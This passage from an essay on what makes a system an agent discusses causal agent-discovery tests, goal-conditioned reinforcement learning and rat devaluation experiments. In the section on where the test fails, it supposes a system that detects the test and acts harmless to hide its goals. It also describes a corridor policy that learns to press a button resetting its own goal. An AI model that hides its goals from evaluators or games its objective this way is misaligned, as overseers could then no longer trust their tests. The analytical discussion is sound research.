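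The identification algorithm uses this graph to find the agents. It labels a variable a decision if a terminal edge points to its mechanism, and a goal (in the paper's terms, a utility) if a terminal edge leaves its mechanism. It assigns decisions and goals connected by terminal edges to the same agent. In the mouse example, the choice is the decision, getting the cheese is the goal, and the position is neither. In a system where X affects Y and Y affects Z, but no mechanism responds to any other, the algorithm finds no agents. A third algorithm works in the opposite direction, starting from a diagram that already labels the decisions and goals and working out which mechanisms each policy should respond to.

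The main theorem states that the first two algorithms recover the correct diagram, including which decisions belong to which agent, if five assumptions hold:

1. Each agent's decisions and goals form one connected group, in which every decision can affect at least one of the agent's goals. No two agents share a goal.
2. After any mechanism intervention, every agent adopts the best policy for its goals, given what the other agents do.
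3. When several policies are equally good, an agent always picks among them in the same order of preference. Otherwise it might switch for no reason, and the experimenter would mistake the switch for a response.
4. Only the policies of agents have terminal edges pointing to them.
5. The experimenter can make any variable depend on its causes according to any deterministic rule.

These are strong assumptions, especially the second. Real mice don't always find the best policy, and neither do people. The theorem therefore shows that the procedure would find ideal players in a system that contained them, but not that every agent is an ideal player or that the definition captures what we mean by an agent.

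With weaker assumptions, the procedure can still find the decisions, but it may also mislabel other things as decisions. The graph must include the agent's goal or an intermediate step towards it, and this must matter enough to the agent to shape its behaviour. The experimenter must be able to make changes that alter the best policy, and the agent must be able to respond to those changes.

Most of the failures that Kenton and colleagues describe occur when the first assumption doesn't hold. For example, a robot that tries to satisfy a person's preferences, which it has to infer from the person's actions, has the same goal as the person, so the algorithm counts the two as a single agent. The algorithm can also miss an agent that can affect its own goal only through the way another agent reacts to its policy.

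### Rocks, thermostats and frozen policies

The rock fails the test because nothing about it would change if the pipe were wider. This is the right answer, and reaching it doesn't require deciding whether to describe the rock as having alternatives, which was the difficulty for MEG. A recording of a grandmaster's moves also fails, because it would play the same moves even if the rules changed so that they began to lose.

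Suppose someone replaces a thermostat's heater with a device that cools the room. The thermostat will keep switching the device on when the room is cold, making the room colder. Because it doesn't adapt, the thermostat on its own isn't an agent. But if its designers had known about the cooling device, they would have built the thermostat differently. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent.

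They reach the same two conclusions about reinforcement learning. A frozen policy is not, in general, an agent, but the training process is, because training in a different environment would have produced a different policy. If someone reversed the joystick, the frozen Atari player would still press left to go left, and would move right. If it had been trained with the reversed joystick, it would have learned to press right to go left.

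This view conflicts with *Agents and Devices*, in which Orseau and colleagues suggest that AlphaGo's policy network counts as an agent because assuming that it wants to win at Go predicts its moves so well. Kenton and colleagues could accept that the prediction works and still deny that the frozen network is an agent. The network plays its moves because training selected them for winning, and it would keep playing them even if the rules changed so that they lost.

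A frozen policy may still have something to do with the goals we worry about. Kenton and colleagues write that, for detecting goal-directed behaviour, the relevant system often includes the process that created the agent, and they regard it as an insight that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from that process. But the goal of the process may differ from the goal we would attribute to the agent. In CoinRun, the training process rewarded reaching the coin and would have responded to a change in that reward, while the policy it produced moved to the right.

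The words "in general" also leave room for exceptions. Suppose a language model with fixed parameters runs in a loop, and a command that used to copy files starts deleting them. Once the results show this, the model may switch to another command. Whether its policy has changed depends on what "policy" means. The rule that maps all the model's input so far to its next action is the same, although the model now copies files differently.

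In a 2023 forum post that builds on the definition, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues deal with cases like this by treating adaptation as a matter of degree. A person who notices the cold puts on a coat, while a species may take many generations to grow thicker fur. Following Dennett, they distinguish adaptation by evolution, experience, planning and learning from others. They think language models probably belong in the last group, because people can teach them things in a prompt. They also suggest measuring how quickly a system adapts, how well it performs afterwards, and how many different changes it can cope with. On this view, a frozen policy that never adapts during use is at one end of a scale, and one that learns from its results within a single task is further along, though neither changes its parameters.

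### One agent or two

Kenton and colleagues also apply the procedure to an actor and a critic, the two parts of the CoinRun system. Their simple version has a single step, and the critic estimates how much reward each action will bring. The action leads to a state of the environment, and the state determines the reward.

In this model, the actor's goal is to choose the action with the highest estimate from the critic, and the critic's goal is to make its estimate match the reward. If Y is the critic's estimate for the chosen action and R is the reward, the critic's utility is −(R − Y)². Suppose the critic gives an estimate of 2 for going left and 5 for going right. The actor goes right, and the reward turns out to be 3. The actor has met its goal, because 5 was the highest estimate available. The critic's utility is −(3 − 5)² = −4, and a lower estimate, closer to 3, would have increased it.

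If the experimenter changes how actions lead to states, the critic's policy changes, because different estimates are now accurate. If the experimenter also holds the critic's policy fixed, the actor's policy doesn't change, because the actor's objective depends only on the critic's estimates. The algorithm therefore identifies the actor and the critic as two agents with different goals.

If we leave the critic out of the graph and keep only the action, the state and the reward, we get one agent that seeks reward. Kenton and colleagues say this description is also accurate, but less detailed. It can leave out important differences between the actor and the critic. In Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun experiment, the critic's estimates were highest just in front of the end wall, but the actor went straight through the wall.

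Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, pointed out to Kenton and colleagues that one could reasonably treat the critic as an agent and the actor as an ordinary part of the system. They reject the resulting diagram because neither the state nor the reward lies on the path from the critic's decision to its goal. The standard analysis would then imply that the system isn't trying to influence either of them, which is plainly wrong for a system trained to earn reward. Their algorithm avoids this mistake by labelling the actor as an agent too.

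The simpler drawing, with one agent, may still be more useful than the drawing with two. It correctly shows that the system has an incentive to influence both the state and the reward. The standard analysis of incentives works for only one agent, so Kenton and colleagues say that two agents would require a new version.

The definition is broad enough to include systems that we don't usually think of as agents. The critic only makes predictions, but it passes the test because it would predict differently if different predictions were accurate. By the same reasoning, AlexNet together with its training would pass, since swapping the labels for cats and dogs in its training photographs would have produced a different classifier.

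### Objections and replies

The procedure takes a list of variables and cannot determine whether the list is a good one. Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with a thermometer. A designer draws a blueprint, someone builds a thermometer from it, and its readings are correct or incorrect. When the graph includes all three variables, the procedure labels the blueprint a decision and correct readings its goal. If the blueprint is left out, the thermometer becomes the decision, in the sense that someone decided to produce that kind of thermometer. If the readings are left out, the blueprint is still a decision, but its goal is a certain kind of thermometer.

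Abel and colleagues use this dependence as part of their case that agency is relative to a frame. The thermometer example supports them less than one might expect, because all three graphs contain an agent and differ only about which variables are its decision and its goal. Zachary Kenton wrote that he expects this to be typical, in a comment on the summary he and his colleagues posted on the AI Alignment Forum. He expects that merging variables may change the number of agents and the labels, but probably not whether there is any agency at all. He added that he had no results to support this. Kenton and colleagues are more cautious in the paper, where they write that the level of detail may affect whether agents are discovered.

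A graph that leaves out the wrong variables can fail to show that a system is an agent. MacDermott and colleagues discuss a Mr Jones who waters his lawn to keep it green. If his sprinkler breaks, he has no agency relative to a graph that contains only the sprinkler and the grass, though he can still walk around the garden. This relativity seems harmless, because the graph covers only his control over the grass, and he has none.

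Two of the paper's six authors have since raised a more serious problem. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott and colleagues point out that the definition doesn't say what makes something a mechanism variable. The same mouse can be described with or without such variables, and the algorithm finds an agent only when they are included. They also object that the algorithm gives only a yes-or-no answer and that it is theoretical, whereas their own measure, MEG, is easy to compute in small examples.

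I think the first complaint is weaker than it seems. A causal graph without mechanism variables describes only how the mouse behaves on this ice with this cheese, and a clockwork toy that always rolled to the right would fit the same graph. The toy and the mouse differ in what they would do if the ice changed, and mechanism variables represent that information. Without them, the algorithm finds no agent because the graph doesn't contain the evidence. MacDermott and colleagues admit that their own measure has the opposite weakness, since a score for behaviour in one environment may not hold in another. They suggest that calculating MEG under a range of interventions might fix this, which would combine the two approaches.

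Applying the test to a physical system still requires dividing its variables into the two kinds. Ryan Carey, commenting on the post by Kenton and colleagues, asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy, and whether an ant fights because something in it represents a desire to save its queen. He doubted that such questions have objectively right answers. He thought the definition clarifies how hard it is to identify agents but doesn't show how to do it in practice.

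Tom Everitt, another co-author, agreed that the method relies on the division but replied that repetition can supply it. In an example from an appendix to the paper, a program repeatedly chooses between slot machines. Its policy in the second round depends on what it chose and won in the first, and its winnings depend on the machine's odds. If we leave the first round's choice and winnings out of the graph, an arrow remains from the odds to the policy. So an observer who knows the ordinary variables of a repeated game can work out the mechanisms and the arrows between them.

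This answers Carey for the slot machines but not for the ant. Everitt said that we would have different reflexes if we had evolved under other conditions, so a reflex gets its agency from evolution, much as a thermostat gets its agency from its designers. He gave the same answer for the ant. This is consistent, but it makes it easy for anything that evolved or was designed to count as an agent because of its origin. Everitt seems to have wanted a narrower category, because he also mentioned "proper agents", which are agents in themselves. He thought that humans would qualify, since we can adapt to a new environment without evolving again, and that the ant probably wouldn't quite. He described his thoughts on this as half-developed.

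In a comment on Kenton and colleagues' LessWrong summary, Roman Leventov objected that the two kinds of variable can't be kept separate in creatures that reflect. The method assumes that a policy stays fixed within each round and changes only between rounds. But a person who slips once may change her mind on the spot about how to cross the ice, and other people can anticipate that she will. In such cases, a single event affects a policy directly, and the graph has no arrow for this. Using the same definition, Leventov also drew the textbook version of the actor-critic system differently, preferring to treat it as one agent, with the critic as part of how the actor decides.

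Running time is another worry. To rule out an arrow between two variables, the procedure in the paper has to try every combination of values for the rest. With 20 variables that have only two values each, this means 2¹⁸, or about 260,000, combinations for a single pair. Kenton guessed, without having looked at it in detail, that the running time would grow with the square of the number of variables, but that is only how the number of pairs grows. Faster methods exist, but they need further assumptions. Everitt replied that the main value of the work is conceptual, and that it's enough if one could run the experiment in principle. This is a reasonable defence of the definition, but it is less help to someone who has a trained network and wants to know what it will do.

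The test's definition of *agency* also specifies little about what happens inside a system. The test would give the same result for a mouse that worked out the effect of the ice and one that just repeated whatever had brought it cheese before. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) groups the definition with others that model agents from the outside, without a mechanism by which the agents initiate their actions, and argues that the resulting interpretation may depend on how much agency the observer assumes.

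A system that has goals can also fail the test. The mouse may not have had enough rounds to learn, or the change may have been too small to alter its best choice. An experimenter can usually tell people that their actions will have different effects. There may be no way to give a frozen network this information, and then it is hard to tell whether the network is indifferent to its effects or lacks information about them. A system might also detect the change but behave as before to appear harmless. Its real goal would then depend on the experimenter's opinion of it, which is not a variable in the graph.

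## How goal-conditioned reinforcement learning works

Engineers can train a network to take a goal as an input, so that people can choose what it aims for. This is called a goal-conditioned policy, and the robot arm among the seven test systems has one. However, there is usually no way to tell a frozen network that its actions now have different effects.

### States, actions and goals

A goal-conditioned decision process adds goals to the usual loop of states, actions and rewards. Yang and Pajarinen (2025), in *Reachability Weighted Offline Goal-conditioned Resampling*, define it by six parts:

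- S, the set of states
- A, the set of actions
- G, the set of possible goals
- P(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′
- r(s, a, g), the reward, which now depends on the goal g
- γ, the discount factor

Each episode begins with a randomly drawn starting state and goal. The policy π(a | s, g) gives the probability of taking action a in state s when the goal is g.

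A goal can specify only part of a state. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski et al., 2017) treats each goal as a test that a state passes or fails. If the state is a position on a floor, with coordinates x and y, a goal might specify only x. In the paper's experiments with a simulated robot arm, the state includes the angles and velocities of the joints and the position and rotation of an object, but the goal specifies only where the object should end up, within some tolerance.

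Most researchers use a sparse reward, one that distinguishes only between being at the goal and not being there. In Yang and Pajarinen's version, it is 0 when the system is close enough to the goal and −1 otherwise. Training looks for a policy that maximises

J(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ, g) ], summed over time steps t

where E is the average over goals, starting states and whatever chance there is in the policy and the environment.

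For example, imagine a system in a corridor of five cells, numbered from left to right. At each step it moves one cell left or right, and moving into an end wall leaves it where it is. A move that ends in the goal cell gives a reward of 0, and any other move gives −1. The system always starts in cell 1, the goal is equally likely to be any other cell, and the episode ends when the system reaches the goal. Without discounting, the best possible returns for goals 2, 3, 4 and 5 are 0, −1, −2 and −3, so the best possible value of J is −1.5.

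If a system always starts at the left end of a corridor, a policy that always moves right can reach every goal without using the goal input. Giving a policy a goal input therefore doesn't guarantee that training will make it use that input. If the system sometimes starts in the middle, it has to move left for some goals and right for others, so always moving right no longer does best.

### From a table of distances to a network

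The idea of learning to reach changing goals goes back to Kaelbling (1993), in *Learning to Achieve Goals*. Her example, in the companion paper *Hierarchical Learning in Stochastic Domains*, is a delivery robot that keeps getting new tasks. Her algorithm has no rewards. It estimates DG(s, a, g), the number of steps needed to get from state s to goal g if the system starts with action a and then takes the best route. After a move from s to s′, it shifts this estimate towards

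1 + min DG(s′, a′, g), over the possible next actions a′

This is the step just taken plus the fewest steps that seem to remain. In the corridor, the correct estimate for moving right from cell 3 towards cell 5 is 2.

The effect of a move doesn't depend on the system's goal, so a move from cell 2 to cell 3 can improve the estimates for every goal, even if the system's goal was cell 1. Kaelbling reports that, with these extra updates, her algorithm learned to reach changing goals with an order of magnitude less data than ordinary Q-learning.

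The drawback is the size of the table, which needs an entry for every combination of state, action and goal. The corridor needs only 5 × 2 × 5 = 50 entries, but a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 squares with four possible moves needs four trillion.

*Universal Value Function Approximators* (Schaul, Horgan and colleagues, 2015) replaced the table with a single function, V(s, g; θ), which has adjustable parameters θ and estimates the long-term reward from state s when the goal is g. One part of the function turns the state into a list of numbers, another part does the same for the goal, and the function calculates the value from the two lists. Unlike a table, it can estimate values for combinations of state and goal that it wasn't trained on.

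### Storing a failure as a success

A sparse reward is easy to specify, but a system learns almost nothing from it until it happens to reach its goal. Before then, every move gets a reward of −1, so the reward doesn't distinguish better moves from worse ones.

Andrychowicz and colleagues illustrate the problem with a row of bits, each 0 or 1. Each action flips one bit, and the system must turn a random starting row into a random target row. With 40 bits there are about a trillion possible rows, so a system that tries moves at random will practically never find the target, and encouraging it to explore more widely doesn't help. In their experiment, DQN (the algorithm behind the Atari player) solved the task only for rows of up to 13 bits.

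One remedy is a shaped reward, which also gives credit for getting closer to the goal. This works for the bit-flipping task, but Andrychowicz and colleagues couldn't train their robot arm on any of its tasks with the shaped rewards they tried. Sometimes the arm learned not to touch the box at all, because a clumsy push could send the box the wrong way and reduce its reward.

Hindsight relabelling changes the recorded goal of a run after the run has ended. Suppose the system's goal is to get from cell 1 to cell 5 in four moves, but it only reaches cell 3. The table shows the rewards for the original goal and for the new goal of reaching cell 3.

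| Move | From | To | Reward if the goal is 5 | Reward if the goal is 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| Left | 2 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Right | 1 | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| Right | 2 | 3 | −1 | 0 |

The algorithm stores both the original version, which failed, and the relabelled one, which succeeded in reaching cell 3. From the relabelled version, the system can learn that moving right from cell 2 is a good way to reach cell 3. Over further runs, the credit spreads back to earlier moves, as it did for the robot collecting cans.

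Relabelling is valid because the goal affects which moves the system chooses but not what those moves do. Moving right from cell 2 leads to cell 3 whatever the goal was. The learning algorithm must be off-policy, as Q-learning is, meaning it can learn from actions chosen by a different policy or for a different goal.

Learning to reach cell 3 also helps the system reach cell 5. A neural network that has learned to move right for cell 3 may do the same for cells further along, and a system that reliably reaches cell 3 is more likely to reach cell 4 by chance. The relabelled goals therefore become harder as the system improves, without anyone planning the sequence.

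With relabelling, DQN solved the bit-flipping task for rows of up to 50 bits. Andrychowicz and colleagues then trained the simulated arm to push a box to a target, to hit a puck so that it slid to a target out of the arm's reach, and to lift a box to a point in the air. The arm learned all three tasks almost perfectly with relabelling and none without it. The arm did best when the algorithm relabelled each move with four or eight later states from the same run. It also learned faster when it trained on many goals instead of one, even when the researchers cared about only one.

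The lifting policy succeeded in two out of five attempts on a physical robot. After it was retrained in simulation with small random errors in its observations, it succeeded in all five.

Relabelling doesn't remove the need to explore. *Generalized Back-Stepping Experience Replay in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2024) points out that the chance of reaching a goal by random exploration falls exponentially with the goal's distance. If the goals people care about are far away, the system may learn a lot about reaching nearby places but nothing about reaching those goals.

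Relabelling can also use goals from other runs. If one recorded run goes from A to B to C and another goes from D to B to E, a system could learn to go from A to E by joining the A-to-B part of the first run to the B-to-E part of the second. But many randomly chosen goals are impossible to reach from a given state, and training on them makes the policy worse. Yang and Pajarinen therefore train a classifier to recognise which goals are probably reachable, and use those more often. They tested this on six simulated manipulation tasks and report that it improved performance significantly, by nearly 50% on one task, turning a block with a robot hand.

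### Goal-conditioned supervised learning

If every run is a success at reaching the place where it ended, a system can learn by imitating its own runs. Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Reach Goals via Iterated Supervised Learning*, turn this idea into an algorithm that needs neither a value function nor human demonstrations:

1. Draw a goal at random.
2. Run the current policy with that goal as its input, and record the states and actions.
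3. Pair each action with every state that came later in the run. Treat the later state as the goal, and note how many steps it took to get there.
4. Train the policy by supervised learning to make each recorded action more probable, given the state, the relabelled goal and the number of steps.
5. Repeat with the improved policy.

Training in step 4 maximises the average of

log π(aₜ | sₜ, g = sₜ₊ₕ, h)

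where h is the number of steps between the action and the later state. The failed corridor run passes through five states, 1, 2, 1, 2 and 3, and so provides ten training examples. One is "in cell 2, with cell 3 as the goal and one step left, move right". A run through 50 states provides 1,225.

Another example from the same run is "in cell 2, with cell 3 as the goal and three steps left, move left". This moves the system away from the goal, but leaves it two moves in which to reach cell 3. The example therefore does no harm under Ghosh and colleagues' objective, which is the probability of being at the goal when time runs out. That objective doesn't reward speed, though in practice the policies they trained took fairly direct routes.

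Ghosh and colleagues prove that improving the imitation score also improves a lower bound on the probability of reaching the goal. This guarantee is weak because the bound includes a penalty of 4T(T − 1)α², where T is the number of steps and α measures how far the new policy differs from the one that collected the data. For 50 steps the penalty is 9,800α², so even an α of 0.01 lowers the bound by 0.98, and a probability can't exceed 1.

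A stronger result holds when nothing in the environment happens by chance and the policy that collects the data sometimes tries every action. The policy with the best imitation score is then also the best at reaching goals. This can fail when chance is involved, because relabelling leaves each goal with only the attempts that reached it. Suppose a risky jump from cell 2 reaches cell 3 one time in ten. Every example labelled "jump, with cell 3 as the goal one step away" comes from a jump that worked, so those examples don't show how often jumping fails.

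The algorithm did about as well as the best established method, or better, in tests on five simulated tasks, including the game Lunar Lander and opening a door with a robot arm. It was much better at pushing objects and at turning an object with a robot hand, and slightly worse at opening the door. Ghosh and colleagues say its main limitation is exploration, because it finds new places only through randomness in its policy.

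The algorithm uses the original goal to generate a run and then ignores it, so the policy gets no feedback on whether it reached that goal. Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Learning from Success and Failure*, argue that this can reinforce bad habits. If a system sets out from A for B and ends up at C, it learns that this was a good way to reach C but not that it was a poor way to reach B. Their version evaluates each run against both the original goal and the one it reached. It also learns from the runs which states are a few steps apart, so nobody has to define what counts as being close to B. In their experiments, it matched or beat the leading relabelling methods, including when the initial policy was badly biased.

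### Value as the probability of getting there

With a sparse reward of −1 per step, the value of an action is roughly minus the number of steps to the goal, which is Kaelbling's distance with the sign changed. Yang and Pajarinen describe another interpretation, in which the value is the probability of being at the goal at some later time. Written out,

Q(s, a, g) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ pₜ(g | s, a), summed over t = 0, 1, 2, …

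where pₜ(g | s, a) is the probability that the system is at g after exactly t steps, if it starts in s with action a and then follows its policy for g.

The value can be read as the chance that the system is at the goal when a clock stops, where the clock has probability 1 − γ of stopping before each step. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the corridor system is in cell 3 with cell 5 as its goal. If it moves right, it arrives after two steps and then stays by pushing against the wall. The value is the chance that the clock runs for at least two steps, which is 0.9² = 0.81. If it moves left first, it needs four steps, and the value is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. For continuous states, such as those of a robot arm, the formula gives a probability density instead.

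Under this interpretation, estimating values becomes a prediction problem. Contrastive reinforcement learning trains two separate networks, a critic and an actor, without needing a reward from the environment. The critic receives a state, an action, one state that came later in the same run, and several states from other runs. It learns to pick out the state that followed. The actor learns to choose the actions that the critic rates highest for the given goal.

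*1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) found that this method improves greatly with very deep networks. Most work in reinforcement learning uses networks of two to five layers, and this paper tested up to 1,024. It scored each policy by how many of 1,000 time steps it spent near its goal. Compared with four layers, networks of up to 64 layers did 2 to 5 times as well at moving objects with a robot arm, over 20 times as well in long mazes, and over 50 times as well on some tasks with a simulated humanoid. The largest ratios reflect very low starting scores. Because no score can exceed 1,000, a fiftyfold gain means the four-layer network scored 20 or less. Still, the deep networks beat other goal-conditioned methods, including ones that use relabelling, on eight of ten tasks.

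The improvement often came in jumps. With a four-layer network, the humanoid fell over or threw itself towards the target, and with 16 layers it walked there upright. In a maze with a wall in the way, it collapsed at the wall with 64 layers and vaulted over the wall with 256. Nobody had given it demonstrations or rewarded it for walking or vaulting, and it learned these movements because they helped it reach its targets.

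### Goals in words

A goal can be anything a network can take as input. *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (Taylor-Davies, Bramley and Lucas, 2026) notes that goals are usually states, but that some researchers express them in natural language or as a level of return. The requested return can be lower than the best one available. For example, the can-collecting robot could get a return of 2.43 by driving into the next room, but if someone asks it for a return of 2, it should pick up the two cans at its wheels.

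When a goal is given in language, the system turns the sentence into a list of numbers, which the policy receives along with its observations. Training then works as before, provided there is some way to tell whether the goal has been met. A program can check a target position by measuring the distance to it, but for "put the block near the wall", someone has to decide what counts as near, and many arrangements will satisfy the request.

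Relabelling is also harder when goals are given in language. Andrychowicz and colleagues assume that one can easily find a goal that any given state satisfies. This is easy for positions, since the system can read off where the block is. For language, a person or a program has to describe what a run achieved, and several descriptions will be true. If the arm has moved a red block to the left-hand wall, the relabelled goal could be "move the red block", "put a block by the wall" or "clear the middle of the table". The choice affects what the policy will later do when it receives those words. Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem by limiting their method to goals that one can match to observable states or check with explicit rules.

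A language model in a loop also receives its task in words, so its prompt serves as a goal input. But its training differs from the methods described here because it consists largely of predicting text. A model can learn to follow instructions without anyone defining a separate reward for each one.

### An ordinary decision process in disguise

Mathematically, a goal-conditioned decision process is an ordinary one in which the state includes the goal. *Hindsight Task Relabelling* (2021) describes goal-conditioned networks in this way, and Andrychowicz and colleagues' algorithm joins the goal to the state before storing either. If the new state is the pair (s, g), then

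P′((s′, g′) | (s, g), a) = P(s′ | s, a) if g′ = g, and 0 otherwise

r′((s, g), a) = r(s, a, g)

The corridor with five cells and five goals becomes an ordinary process with 25 states. It is like five separate corridors, one for each goal, and the system can't cross between them during an episode. A single reward function covers all 25 states and rewards the system for being in the cell that matches the goal, so each corridor has a different rewarding cell.

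A goal-conditioned policy therefore has the same form of decision process as a policy with a fixed task, because the goal is just one more part of the network's input. If an Atari game displayed an arrow pointing to the door the player had to reach, the arrow would be a goal input for the frozen Atari player, though its engineers might just call it part of the screen. Anyone who thinks that only one of these policies is an agent needs a reason that doesn't depend on the formalism.

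The ordinary description leaves out the useful fact that moves have the same effects in all five corridors. Kaelbling's updates and hindsight relabelling both depend on this. A learning algorithm that treated the 25 states as unrelated would have to learn the effect of moving right separately in each corridor.

The ordinary description also makes it easier to see that training rewards matching the goal, not reaching any particular cell. In the standard setup, no action can change the goal during an episode. Suppose instead that the corridor system could press a button that sets the goal to its current cell. A policy trained in this modified corridor would learn to press the button, because doing so produces a match at once, without a walk to cell 5. Ordinary goal-conditioned training neither encourages nor discourages this behaviour, since the situation never arises.

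### Three things called a goal

So "goal" can mean the training objective, the goal input or the attributed goal, and these can all differ in a single episode. Suppose engineers train a robot in the corridor by giving it a cell number and rewarding it if it ends up in that cell. They also light a lamp above the correct cell so that they can follow what is happening. The robot can see the lamp through its camera, so it could learn to follow either the number or the light and earn the same reward.

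The engineers freeze the policy. Later, someone enters the number 3 while the lamp above cell 5 is still on from an earlier test, and the robot goes to cell 5.

- The training objective was to end up in whichever cell the number names.
- The goal input is cell 3.
- The attributed goal, for an observer who has seen the robot follow the lamp in many tests, is to reach the lit cell.

The senses differ even when the robot obeys perfectly. If someone enters 3 on Monday and 5 on Tuesday, the goal input changes but the training objective stays the same. An observer could attribute a new goal to the robot each day, or a single goal of going to whichever location the entered number specifies. Both attributions predict where the robot will go on those two days, but only the second predicts where it will go if someone enters 2 on Wednesday.

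A goal input can come from the system itself rather than a person, and it may be impossible to achieve. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, 2025) studied systems that generate their own targets as they plan. Most of them accepted impossible targets and behaved erratically trying to reach them. Zhao added a component that estimates whether each target is feasible and rejects those that aren't, which improved performance considerably.

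A goal that an observer attributes to an agent can also become the input to a goal-conditioned policy. Taylor-Davies and colleagues recorded simulated characters moving around a grid, in one case to collect fruit. One network gave each recorded run a label, and another learned to predict the character's moves from that label. Neither network received any information about the characters' actual goals, so the labels were goals inferred from behaviour. The researchers then used the second network as a goal-conditioned policy, with the same labels as its input.

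Researchers sometimes blur these distinctions. Zhang and colleagues distinguish the goal a system starts with from the outcome it achieves and from the relabelled goal, but they describe the starting goal as what the agent "intended to achieve". At the start of training, the policy may move at random. If someone gives the system cell 5 as its goal input and it wanders between cells 1 and 2, nothing about its behaviour suggests that it intended to reach cell 5.

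## Whether a goal-conditioned policy is an agent

A robot that goes to whichever cell someone names seems more like an agent than one that can only go right. The argument behind this impression has two premises:

1. Anything that varies its behaviour with its goals, so as to achieve them, is an agent.
2. A goal-conditioned policy varies its behaviour with its goals, so as to achieve them.

If both are true, a goal-conditioned policy is an agent. The claim that all agents vary their behaviour in this way would be easier to defend, but the conclusion wouldn't follow from it, because things that aren't agents might do the same.

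### The rat that went off its food

Psychologists ask a similar question about animals. Suppose a hungry rat has learned to press a lever that delivers food. It may press because it wants the food and has learned that pressing brings it. Or the food may have strengthened a reflex, so that the sight of the lever triggers a press and the rat would press regardless of what came out. Both explanations predict the same behaviour as long as the rat likes the food. Psychologists therefore use a devaluation test, in which they change what the rat likes and see whether it still presses.

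Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, ran the test in two experiments:

1. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for one kind of food. They also received a second kind of food, which didn't depend on pressing.
2. The researchers gave each rat an aversion to one of the foods. For the experimental group it was the food that pressing had earned, and for the control group it was the free food.
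3. The rats could press the lever again, but pressing no longer produced anything.

To create the aversion, the researchers let the rats eat the food and injected them with lithium chloride, which made them ill. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) report in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* that the earned food was sucrose pellets and that the rats ate fewer of them after several such pairings.

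In both experiments, the rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than the rats with an aversion to the free food. No food came out during the test, so a rat couldn't discover then that pressing now led to something nasty. It had to combine two things it had learned separately, that pressing brings these pellets and that these pellets are nasty. Illness alone can't explain the difference, since both groups had been ill, and later tests confirmed that their aversions were about equally strong. The two foods came on separate days in the first experiment and alternated within each session in the second, so the result didn't depend on keeping them on separate days.

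Some rats fail the test. Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, describes rats that kept pressing for a food they would have refused to eat, which psychologists call a habit. When a rat can press at any time, about 360 rewarded presses can be enough to create one. In other experiments, rats could earn food only during a 30-second tone. When only about half of the tones brought food, rats still passed the test after roughly 1,054 rewarded presses, but when every tone brought food, rats formed a habit. Bouton suggests that they paid less attention to what they were doing once the food became predictable.

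Among the seven test systems, the frozen Atari player resembles a rat with a habit. If its owners want it to lose, they have no input for changing its goal, so it keeps playing to win until they retrain it. The robot arm is more like the rat that stops pressing. When someone enters a new target, the arm moves the block there without further training.

This comparison unfairly favours the arm in one respect. The rats' reduced pressing was informative because they had never practised with a lever that delivered food they disliked. The arm has practised with many targets and may only be repeating what it did for each. A fair comparison would use targets that were not in its training.

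The test also applies to particular actions, not to a whole animal. Balleine and colleagues trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in order for a sucrose solution. Half pulled a chain and then pressed a lever, and the other half did the reverse. Some rats received the injection immediately after tasting the sucrose, and others received it six hours later, too late to create an aversion. The next day, the rats with an aversion performed the second action less than the others, but performed the first just as often. In another experiment, the first action declined only in rats that had tasted the sucrose again after their illness. So a rat can fail the test with one action and pass it with the next. A rat with a habit of pressing a lever can also still pursue goals in the rest of its life, whereas the Atari player has no behaviour other than its habit.

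### A thermostat with a dial

A frozen policy receives the goal as one more set of numbers alongside its observations. In the corridor of five cells, someone could write a table listing the right move for each of the 25 combinations of position and goal. A machine that looked up its moves in this table would go to any cell we gave it as a goal. If we don't think this machine is an agent, for the reasons Block's stored conversations suggest, then a system doesn't become an agent just by varying its behaviour with a goal input.

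The natural reply is to test the machine on a goal it never had in training, such as cell 3. A table built from that training has no entries for cell 3, but a policy that has learned to compare its position with the number it receives can walk there on the first attempt.

A harder test is to combine goals. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, build combinations into a minimal definition of a general agent. Their agent is a goal-conditioned policy that copes with a large set of goals, including sequences ("do this, then that") and alternatives ("do this or that"). For every goal in the set, the policy must satisfy

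P(success) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(success under the best policy)

where δ is the highest failure rate allowed. In one of their examples, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine or find an engineer. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that the repair would succeed with probability 0.3 and that the robot could find an engineer with probability 0.8. A robot that always attempts the repair has a failure rate of 1 − 0.3/0.8, or about 0.63. To keep the rate low over many goals like this one, a policy has to choose suitable means, which takes more than matching its position to a target.

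But success with new goals rules out memorised answers but not a very simple rule. If someone sets a thermostat to 17.3 degrees, a setting nobody has used before, it will keep the room at about that temperature, though all it does is compare two numbers. Anyone who accepts the argument for the robot arm therefore seems committed to accepting it for the thermostat.

Some people will accept this, since the standard for minimal agency is meant to be low. But suppose someone glues the dial at 20 degrees. The argument no longer applies, because the thermostat can't vary its behaviour with different goals, yet it still keeps the room warm in exactly the same way. If it was pursuing a temperature before, it still is. Similarly, a person with one lifelong ambition is no less an agent than someone whose ambitions change every week.

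So the ability to take on different goals is better understood as evidence of agency than as agency itself. If we change only the goal, and the behaviour changes to suit it, we learn that the goal was controlling the behaviour. The devaluation test provides the same kind of evidence about a rat.

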